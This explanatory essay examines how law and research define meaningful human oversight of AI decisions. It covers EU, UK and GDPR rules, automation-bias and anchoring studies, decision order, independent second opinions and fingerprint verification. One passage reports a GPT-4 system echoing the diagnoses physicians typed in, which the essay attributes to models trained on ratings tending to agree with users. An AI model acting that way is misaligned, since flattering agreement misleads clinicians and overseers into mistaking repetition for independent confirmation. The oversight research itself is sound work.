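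A patient's lawyer could argue that Article 26(2) already requires unaided ability in some settings. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". If a missed bleed leaves no outward sign, only someone who can read the scan can catch it, so the competence "necessary" for effective oversight must include reading scans. This argument is good for head scans, but it would fail for a translation tool whose worst errors show up in a count of clauses, because catching those errors takes less competence. Even for head scans, Article 26(2) sets no level of accuracy and does not mention testing the doctor with the tool switched off, so a hospital could probably satisfy it with a job description and a training certificate.

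The amendments have weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. According to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, they should now only take measures to support its development, because a stricter duty burdened smaller companies. The change weakens the alternative route to competence, in which the overseer knows the system's typical errors but cannot do the task herself. It does not affect a radiologist's skill at reading scans, because AI literacy is knowledge about AI.

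The clearest trace of the procedure reading is in Article 6(3)(c), which exempts some systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk category. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses this exception. One condition is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. An example would be a tool that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given. H0 then exists before the AI does anything, but the Act treats this as a reason to exempt the system from the oversight duties. It does not require other overseers to record H0 first. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, without prior review by an authority, and that it is unclear how anyone would prove that the system had not influenced the human.

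### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to enable awareness of the bias as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, if automation bias occurs, it could be evidence that the provider or the deployer has failed in its duty.

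Someone would then have to prove that automation bias occurred. A legal case usually concerns one decision or a few. If the emergency doctor confirmed one scan wrongly, he may have trusted the tool too much, or he may have looked carefully and missed a faint bleed. Only a pattern over many decisions could distinguish the two. Re-running the hospital's process as an experiment would probably cost too much, and courts have no standardised test for automation bias. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only viable method. A psychologist could examine what the hospital told its overseers about automation bias and how quickly they decided, since a log showing four seconds per scan would be strong evidence that they relied too much on the tool.

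Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who accepts the list may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have judged that the process was fair. EU discrimination law relies less on statistics than on context and does not bind her to the provider's threshold.

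A duty to be able to judge unaided would also be hard to enforce in hiring, because an examiner cannot mark a recruiter's judgements without agreed answers. Where later evidence settles the answer, as it often does for head scans, such a duty would be easier to enforce than the duty of awareness. An examiner can give a radiologist fifty old scans and count her mistakes, but cannot measure her awareness of her own bias that way. More generally, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes effective oversight, which the law already requires, among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

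Laux and Ruschemeier also criticize the law for placing the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in a shift, how tired she is and what training she gets. They argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26(2), although that article does not mention automation bias. They also warn of a perverse incentive, because a provider that wants to show it has acted against automation bias could add expressions of doubt to its system's outputs so that overseers override them more often. This would add harmful overrides as well as useful ones, and the harmful ones would hurt the deployer and the people whose correct results the overseer overturned.

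### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

European data protection law starts with whether a human took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. A company that meets none of these exceptions has an obvious reason to give an employee some part in the decision.

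In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. "Competence" here could mean skill or merely formal power. The duty to consider all the data suggests it means skill, since a reviewer who can't interpret the data can hardly consider it. But the guidelines don't require her to form a view before seeing the system's score, or to show that she could decide without it.

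In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay and sells them to banks. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, not the agency. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

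The ruling comes closest to the same-conclusion reading, because it concerns how far the outcome depends on the score. A bank might reply that its staff would have refused the same people anyway, as the Wisconsin court reasoned about the sentence in *Loomis*. The Court of Justice relied on the general pattern of refusals, which an outsider can observe. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has formal and substantive power to decide. On that reading, having an experienced loan officer who could assess applicants well alone would not prevent a bank's decisions from counting as automated if the officer followed the score almost every time. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

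An overseer who nearly always follows a score looks suspicious, but that doesn't prove they are a rubber stamp. In the thousand cases, the overseer who raised the number of correct decisions to 915 still approved 895 of the AI's answers. Someone who approved 895 at random would have the same agreement rate but make the decisions worse. The better the AI, the more often a good overseer should agree with it, so a legal test based on agreement alone becomes less informative as AI improves.

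The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not specify what a meaningful reviewer must be able to do, but ministers may make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Whether involvement is meaningful also matters less than before, because an organisation may now generally automate a significant decision completely if it informs the person and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

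Guidance on AI from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described meaningful involvement before the Act. Under it, reviewers should actively check a recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh it against all the available input data and additional factors. A loan officer who follows this guidance has to look at the applicant's circumstances as well as the score, so the guidance is closer to the ability reading than Article 14(4) of the AI Act is. But it still permits her to see the score first, and it sets no standard for how well she would decide without the score.

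### Improvement as the measure of meaningful oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has proposed defining meaningful oversight by its results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement "improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". The document states that it offers no legal interpretation, so a court need not follow it.

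In the thousand cases, the overseer whose overrides raised the total to 915 meets the definition, but the one whose overrides left it at 900 does not, even though their unaided ability is the same. The clerk who notices a missing clause in the Japanese contract also meets it, because he improves the translation. The definition therefore depends on how well overseers can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, which none of the three readings measures. Unlike the binding rules, it would also require an organisation to know how often the AI was right without the human.

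The EDPS adds a presumption that fits with the SCHUFA ruling. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and design the oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police in England used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS also observes that people may hesitate to challenge a system that works on specialised data because they feel unqualified. The ability to judge a case unaided may help, since a radiologist who reads scans every day has more reason to trust her own doubts than the emergency doctor. But she may also keep quiet if her employer punishes overrides that turn out to be wrong.

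### What "competence" leaves open

The law does not require anyone to show how accurately an overseer decides without the AI, or to repeat that check after she has worked with it for five years. The claim that the law already demands unaided ability rests mostly on the word "competence" in the EU and UK rules and on the clinician's "own judgment" in the American guidance. These phrases support only a weaker claim, that an organisation takes a legal risk if it appoints someone who cannot understand the cases at all. The risk is greatest where nobody could notice an error without doing the task.

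Professional licensing fills part of this gap. Radiologists must pass examinations before practising, and the FDA probably relies on such qualifications when it expects sufficient training. But a licence covers a whole profession rather than a particular kind of scan, and many recruiters, loan officers and benefits clerks have no licence. An organisation that wants counterfactual independence has to write it into its own policy or contracts, including the accuracy it expects and the date of the next check. Proposals for compulsory tests of oversight would go further than any of the rules below.

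| Test | What it examines | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption, fourth condition | Whether the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation | Ability, but to assess reasons and not to reach the conclusion |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Understanding of the system, awareness of bias, power to override | None; mainly counterfactual influence |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate verification of a biometric match by two people | Procedure, though both may see the match first |
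| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Ability, where errors are invisible to anyone who cannot do the task |
| AI Act, Article 6(3)(c) | Whether a human assessment was complete before the AI's | Procedure, as a ground for exemption |
| GDPR, Article 22, regulators' guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision, use of all relevant data | Ability, without a set level |
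| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the decision draws on the score | Same conclusion, judged by the general pattern |
| UK Act of 2025 and earlier guidance | Meaningful involvement, including active review of the data | Ability, without a set level |
| EDPS definition (not binding) | Whether involvement improves decisions | None; discrimination |

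## When to show the advice, and what anchoring studies found

The legal tests mostly don't specify when the overseer should see the AI's advice. A hospital can show the radiologist the tool's result together with the scan (the AI-first order) or withhold it until she has recorded her own reading (the human-first order). In the AI-first order, she may never form her own judgement. The human-first order requires her to form one, but she may then cling to it when the AI is right.

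The human-first order preserves H0, her judgement without the advice. She searches the whole scan with no highlighted region to draw her eye, and the hospital gets a record of what she concluded. She has to read every scan in full, though, so the tool saves her little work. The AI-first order makes the advice more useful, because she can take it into account before she has a position to defend and can spend her time on the regions the tool marks. But seeing the advice first may anchor her, and nobody will know what she would have concluded alone.

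### How strongly wrong advice pulls

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested category for each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

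*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. A hospital that checked their work only on such cases would not learn that the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced readers more than half the time. The review warns against applying these percentages to practice because the tool was simulated.

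A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found more resistance among experts. Nine readers read 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Thirty readings per group are enough to show that the novices were vulnerable, but too few to establish that experts are immune.

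### Whether deciding first helps

These studies measured how much wrong advice influences people, but did not test whether answering first reduces that influence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of several ways to make people think harder. The researchers recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either chose for themselves first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

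Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these three obstacles than when they saw the suggestion immediately, but the obstacles did not eliminate that reliance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so an employer that makes everyone decide first may help its most careful overseers and do little for the others. The main comparison pools the three obstacles, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from deciding first.

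In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of when professionals see AI advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's estimates with the image. The other made provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise their diagnoses.

The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. To the researchers' surprise, they rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is worrying, because a third person should look at cases where a competent reader and a good tool disagree.

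Seeing the AI's estimates immediately made the radiologists only marginally more accurate. The AI was more accurate than they were, but they also accepted its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully. Deciding first took no extra time, but these were study volunteers who read attentively in both groups. On a busy ward, a doctor who sees the AI's result first may be tempted to glance at it and click "confirm", in which case deciding first would take far longer.

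Psychologists described the reluctance to revise long before AI advice became common. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. People moved towards the adviser's estimates but gave more weight to their own, a habit known as egocentric discounting. Suppose someone guesses 1830, sees an estimate of 1850 and settles on 1836. She has moved 6 of the 20 years, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. If she and the adviser are equally good at dates and make unrelated errors, a weight of 0.5 would be more accurate on average. One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's.

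A yes-or-no diagnosis has no halfway point, so a radiologist who discounts the advice keeps her first answer. Having her answer before she sees the advice therefore replaces one bias with another. The effect on accuracy depends on how often her first answer is better than the AI's.

### Lay people and physicians in the same study

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The figures here come from the preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published under a new title in August 2026. The 623 lay people judged whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph alone.

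Each participant judged 12 images. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 for each lay person and on an average of 9.5 for the physicians. The researchers randomly assigned people to an order and to one of four kinds of advice: a bare prediction with a confidence level, a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. In the human-first order, people answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. In the AI-first order, they answered with the advice in view, then answered again with it hidden.

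Among the lay people who answered alone first, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent once they saw the advice. Advice had the largest effects when it came with a written explanation, raising accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was correct and lowering it by 21.1 when it was wrong. The figures for predictions without an explanation were 8.6 and 14.6. Overall accuracy rose only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, advice with a written explanation would lower overall accuracy once the AI's own accuracy fell below about 61 per cent.

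These people had already committed to an answer, and many of them still abandoned a correct one after seeing wrong advice. The human-first order offered weak protection to people with little skill of their own.

The physicians reacted differently. Without advice, they put the correct disease first in 11.5 per cent of cases and included it among their three answers in 16.1 per cent. With the AI's advice, these figures rose to about 33 and 60 per cent. Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes their expertise as a firewall.

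That description is too generous, because a physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway loses no accuracy by accepting a wrong suggestion, and these physicians would usually have been wrong. Better evidence that they resisted the AI is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on it more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians also resisted good advice. The AI named the correct disease in about 79 per cent of cases, so in at least roughly a fifth of all cases, a physician saw the correct answer and left it off a list with room for three.

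The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. After both rounds, the human-first lay people were 0.5 points more accurate than the AI-first ones, and the human-first physicians were 2 points less accurate. But the estimate for physicians is uncertain, ranging from 9 points less accurate to 5 points more accurate.

The case for deciding first therefore depends on deference. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if they were correct only on images that the AI also got right. Showing the AI's advice first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written explanations. The lead author describes deference among physicians in that condition as particularly strong, according to Columbia DBMI. But none of these increases was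 statistically significant after the researchers controlled for differences between participants. For physicians who saw a prediction without an explanation, the order made practically no difference.

The measure also works poorly for physicians, because it counts ignorance as deference. Most of them saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI entirely and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance of getting two such images wrong, and would then count as deferential. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), a report by MIT's news service, prominently features the result that the most deferential participants were the least accurate without help, but the definition produces some of that correlation by itself.

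The study's results fit the idea that early advice anchors people. They also support a suggestion Zewe reports, that users state a hypothesis before the AI adds other possibilities. But they don't show that physicians who decide first catch more of an AI's errors.

### A trial in which the AI-first group did better

Anyone who wants to require people to decide before they see the AI's advice needs to account for *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The researchers gave 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. For each case, the physicians listed three diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale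 without knowing which group it came from.

In one group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first worked out their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

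| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

The 75 per cent is the human-first group's average score before they saw the AI's answers. The published article doesn't explain why it gives two figures for the AI alone, but the higher one may come from the median of 89.5 per cent mentioned in its discussion. By either figure, the AI scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

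The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant either, but Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a 1.7-point disadvantage for the AI-first order to a 7.6-point advantage. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. This difference was significant, but the uncertainty is still large, from about 1 point to 16.

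The AI-first group also spent less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688. When the researchers excluded six physicians in the other group who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds. For a doctor with twenty such cases a day, that difference would add up to about half an hour.

Seeing the advice second did improve scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All 14 physicians who never discussed a case with the AI still changed at least one answer after reading its analysis. As a group, the physicians revised their answers more readily than Fogliato's radiologists, perhaps because the AI gave reasons and criticised the physicians' own, whereas the radiologists saw only estimates and flags.

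The trial measured the average quality of answers, not how well physicians catch the AI's errors, which would need trials with deliberately wrong advice. A group that accepted nearly everything from an AI scoring 87 or 90 per cent would have done very well, so the higher AI-first score may reflect either good judgement about the advice or simply more deference to it. The distinction may not matter to a hospital that only wants better diagnoses, but it matters a great deal to one that counts the physician's signature as a check.

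### When the AI anchors on the human

Everett and colleagues then found a problem in the human-first group that lay in the AI's output rather than the physicians' psychology. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, they checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's initial ones. It did in one AI-first case (3 per cent) and 14 human-first cases (48 per cent). For recommended next steps, the figures were 24 per cent in the AI-first group and 52 per cent in the human-first group.

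This probably happened because the human-first physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently, but its analysis followed their answers. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. The comparison is small and the researchers made it only after the trial, but a difference of 14 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance.

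In Goldman's terms, the AI had become something like the guru's follower, whose agreement adds little or no support. If it lists a physician's three diagnoses because she typed them in, she may mistake its agreement for confirmation and be worse off than if she had never asked. A second opinion is independent only if neither opinion influenced the other, and a record that she decided first proves only that her view did not come from the AI.

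This also offers another explanation for the 8.9 points. The human-first physicians may have scored lower because they discounted good advice, or because the advice they got was worse, since it partly repeated their own views. The trial can't separate the two. If the repetition was the main cause, a hospital could keep the human-first order and recover much of the loss by having the software run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and show it once the physician has recorded an answer. Image tools such as the head-scan tool usually work this way already, since they receive only the scan. The problem arises mainly with chat systems, where the physician decides what to type.

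Instructions to physicians are not a reliable substitute. In a supervised one-hour session, six of the 43 human-first physicians did not follow the procedure. Some of them pasted in only the case, which would have given them a more independent answer.

### What happens when they disagree

The order of judgment and advice only partly determines the outcome. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, always before seeing ChatGPT's advice. When the two diagnoses differed, the system gave the physician the option to revise. The four groups of 24 differed only in what they were told about responsibility for the diagnosis, at the beginning and again before their final answer.

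Physicians who received no such statement got 59 per cent of the final diagnoses right. Telling them they bore full responsibility made no difference (60 per cent), and telling them they shared it equally with the AI's developers may have reduced accuracy (50 per cent). Accuracy reached 72 per cent with a "dynamic" arrangement, in which reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The groups were small, but the advantage over physicians who received no statement was statistically significant.

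That is a range of 22 points within a single order, far more than the difference between orders in either of the two larger studies. A hospital that makes radiologists decide first and then asks only "keep or change?" has probably neglected the more important part of the design. It could instead require a reason for keeping or changing the reading, or automatically send the scan to a colleague. Automatic referral would also deal with the reluctance of Fogliato's radiologists to ask for a colleague's opinion.

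### Choosing an order

In the thousand cases from earlier, only the overseer is right in 75 and only the AI is right in 225. Suppose that when she sees the advice first, she overrides the AI in 30 of the 75 and 9 of the 225, which gives 921 correct decisions. Suppose instead that she decides first, and that this makes her more willing to override the AI whether it is right or wrong, so she overrides it in 60 of the 75 and 45 of the 225. She then corrects twice as many of the AI's errors, but the number of correct decisions falls to 915.

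Deciding first has gained 30 useful overrides at the price of 36 harmful ones. It is worth it if a useful override prevents, on average, more than 1.2 times as much harm as a harmful one causes. More generally, a hospital should prefer the human-first order if

(extra useful overrides) × (harm each prevents) > (extra harmful overrides) × (harm each causes),

after adding the cost of the extra time to the right-hand side.

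Accuracy affects this comparison because it determines how often each kind of override is possible. The table assumes that the overseer and the AI make unrelated errors.

| Overseer alone | AI alone | Only overseer right, per 1,000 | Only AI right, per 1,000 | Order to start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 225 | 75 | Human first |
| 80% | 80% | 160 | 160 | Human first |
| 75% | 90% | 75 | 225 | Human first if the AI's errors are grave and hard to see, otherwise AI first |
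| 75% | 98% | 15 | 245 | AI first, with a random sample decided first |

In the last row, even an overseer who caught every AI error she could catch would add only 15 correct decisions. If she also wrongly overrode the AI in more than about 6 per cent of the 245, she would do more harm than good. The balance also shifts towards showing the AI's advice first when she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If her unaided accuracy is close to chance, making her decide first produces a record of guesses. The order then hardly matters, because she can catch only the errors that someone with no skill at the task would notice.

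These are starting points for average cases, and it can matter more whether the likely error is a missed bleed or a false alarm. When the head-scan tool reports a clear scan, a useful override finds a missed bleed, while a harmful one leads to another reading. A radiologist should therefore readily question a clear result, even if the tool is much better than she is. She should be more reluctant to dismiss a reported bleed, because a harmful override may send home a patient who is bleeding.

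To choose the cases in which the radiologist decides before seeing the tool's advice, the hospital has to use something that does not depend on the tool's output, such as the patient's symptoms or a random draw. If it withheld the advice only when the tool found nothing, she would soon learn that a withheld result means "clear", and the advice would anchor her even though she never saw it. The hospital can still treat disagreements differently, for instance by sending any scan on which either she or the tool detects a bleed to a second radiologist.

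A hospital that shows the AI's advice first still needs the random sample, because otherwise it has no record of H0. If a doctor handles 200 results a day and has to decide on one in twenty before seeing the advice, that means ten full readings a day. These also give the doctor some practice at working alone.

### How to tell that the order is failing

An AI-first order is failing if the overseer's overrides are no better than random. The override rate is as poor a measure of this as the agreement rate was in the SCHUFA case. In the example above, 30 of the overseer's 39 overrides were right, compared with about four if she had picked 39 cases at random. Her overrides were this accurate even though their low number looks like severe anchoring, given that she would have disagreed with the AI in 300 cases had she judged them alone.

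When decisions are yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally serious, an overseer improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. A hospital can check this wherever later scans or operations reveal the correct answer. It should also count the AI errors she approved, since someone who makes one correct override a year has a perfect record but provides little protection. Falling reading times are a warning sign that is available before any outcomes are known.

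Failures of the human-first order are harder to notice, because the records can look exemplary. If the AI is much more accurate than the overseer but her final accuracy stays close to what she achieves alone, she is discounting its advice. The hospital can check how often she switched when she and the AI disagreed and the AI proved right. Her first readings may also become perfunctory. In Fogliato's software, every finding started at "no" and 0 per cent, so a tired reader could have recorded a provisional diagnosis without looking at the image. A form with no default answers would make this harder, and a sudden increase in first readings that take only a few seconds would reveal it.

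If a chat system gives the advice, the hospital should also run a sample of cases through it twice, once with the physician's answer and once without. If the AI's diagnoses are closer to hers when her answer is included, her colleagues should stop treating its agreement as confirmation of her diagnosis.

Whichever order it uses, the hospital needs to compare the final decisions with those of the overseer alone and those of the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) shows how a single comparison can mislead, by reanalysing data from clinicians who judged melanoma cases with and without AI support. With support, they were 8.4 points more accurate than without it, but 2.1 points less accurate than the AI alone. The second gap was close to the limit of statistical significance. When the AI also gave explanations, the clinicians were 3.3 points less accurate than the AI alone. On a coding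 benchmark, by contrast, humans and an AI agent together solved 31.11 per cent of the tasks, compared with 18.89 per cent for humans alone and 0.67 per cent for the agent alone.

AI helped the melanoma clinicians, so they would pass any review that checked only for that. But their involvement did not improve the system's decisions, so it was not meaningful oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition. Changing when people see the advice might help, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that the problem is asking them to judge advice at all, because they are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rely on it too little. It proposes a procedure that never shows them the advice.

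## Using the human as an independent second opinion

An overseer who never sees the AI's answer can neither approve nor reject it. Instead, she and the AI judge the case separately, and the hospital compares their judgements. The hospital loses whatever she might have learned from the AI's reasons, but it gets two judgements that have not influenced each other.

In the thousand cases from earlier, the overseer is right in 75 per cent, the AI is right in 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 700 cases and are right in 675 of those, or 96.4 per cent. They disagree in the other 300, and the AI is wrong in 75 of those, or 25 per cent. Comparing the answers thus narrows the search for 75 of the AI's 100 errors to 300 cases, and a specialist's time is best spent on those.

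Goldman's ratio shows how an independent second opinion differs from approval. The overseer agrees with 75 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 25 per cent of its wrong ones, so her agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3. Approval by the skilful overseer in the earlier example, who saw the advice, multiplied them by about 2.4.

### How shared errors destroy the gain

The multiplier of 3 depends on the overseer's errors being unrelated to the AI's. In the less optimistic version of the thousand cases, the overseer is right in only 30 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. The two agree 790 times, but their shared answer is right in only 91.1 per cent of those cases, barely better than the AI alone, and the multiplier falls to 1.14. The overseer is as accurate as before and has still not seen the advice, but now gives the same wrong answer as the AI in 70 of its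 100 errors.

A second opinion can repeat the first one's error when both rely on the same evidence. Two people who read the same image will both miss a tumour that it does not show. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that retrospective studies have examined interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, and found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only about 20 to 30 per cent of them. More readers might have caught those cancers, but probably few of the others.

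Training can have the same effect. An AI that learns from clinicians' labels may learn to miss what clinicians miss. The developer of Transpara, a mammography system, used biopsy results to label cancers and included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. This should make the system's errors less like a radiologist's.

It also helps if the human and the AI have different information. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) cite the argument that humans and AI combine best when each has useful information that the other lacks, such as digital records for the AI and experience for the human. For example, a radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs last night, while the AI tool receives only the scan.

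### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners had to deal with these problems long before AI advice became common. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. The FBI's computer searched a large database and returned 20 candidates with similar prints. An FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a supervisor agreed.

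In April, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its match and arrested Mayfield in May. An independent court-appointed expert also confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified the print as an Algerian man's and the FBI withdrew its identification.

Four experts had agreed, but the last three knew that someone before them had declared a match. The US Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2006, also found circular reasoning. The two prints were unusually similar, and after finding about ten points of resemblance, the examiners began to see further features in the blurred Madrid print because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

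The computer search added to the danger. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the one from the crime scene, and the search puts those prints at the top of the list. Any AI that ranks candidates does something similar, so the errors that reach the overseer tend to be plausible.

The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues used the case in an experiment in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They said it was the pair from the Mayfield error and asked the examiners to ignore that information. Only one examiner called the pair a match again. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

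In a second experiment, six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own old cases. Half of the pairs came with a misleading detail, such as a suspect's confession. The examiners changed 6 of their 48 decisions, including 2 of the 24 without a misleading detail. The samples are tiny, and telling examiners in the first experiment that a pair was a notorious mistake was an extreme suggestion. The experiments show that context can reverse an expert's judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

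The procedural remedy is blind verification, in which a second examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first concluded. The FBI has since introduced it for some cases. If a laboratory sends only declared matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first one's conclusion, so the laboratory has to mix in other comparisons.

A large 2011 test by Bradford Ulery and colleagues suggests that a second, independent examination of fingerprints is worth the trouble. The 169 examiners declared a false match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between prints from different people, and missed 7.5 per cent of true matches. A second examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones. It might still have failed in Madrid, where two prints looked so alike that they could also have misled an examiner working alone.

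### Second readers in mammography

Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second reader in the Netherlands adds without knowing the first reader's decision. Cancer detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, and recalls rose from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent. The programme recalled about seven or eight more women for each additional cancer it found.

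Some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so second readings with and without that knowledge can be compared. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison using data on 1.12 million women in England, and summarised an earlier Dutch comparison.

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
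| **Netherlands: sensitivity** | 83% | 76% |
| **Netherlands: women recalled** | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| **England: sensitivity** | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| **England: women recalled** | 3.96% | 4.16% |

Hiding the first decision raised sensitivity (the share of cancers that the screening finds) in the Netherlands and made no difference to it in England. Recalls rose in one country and fell in the other.

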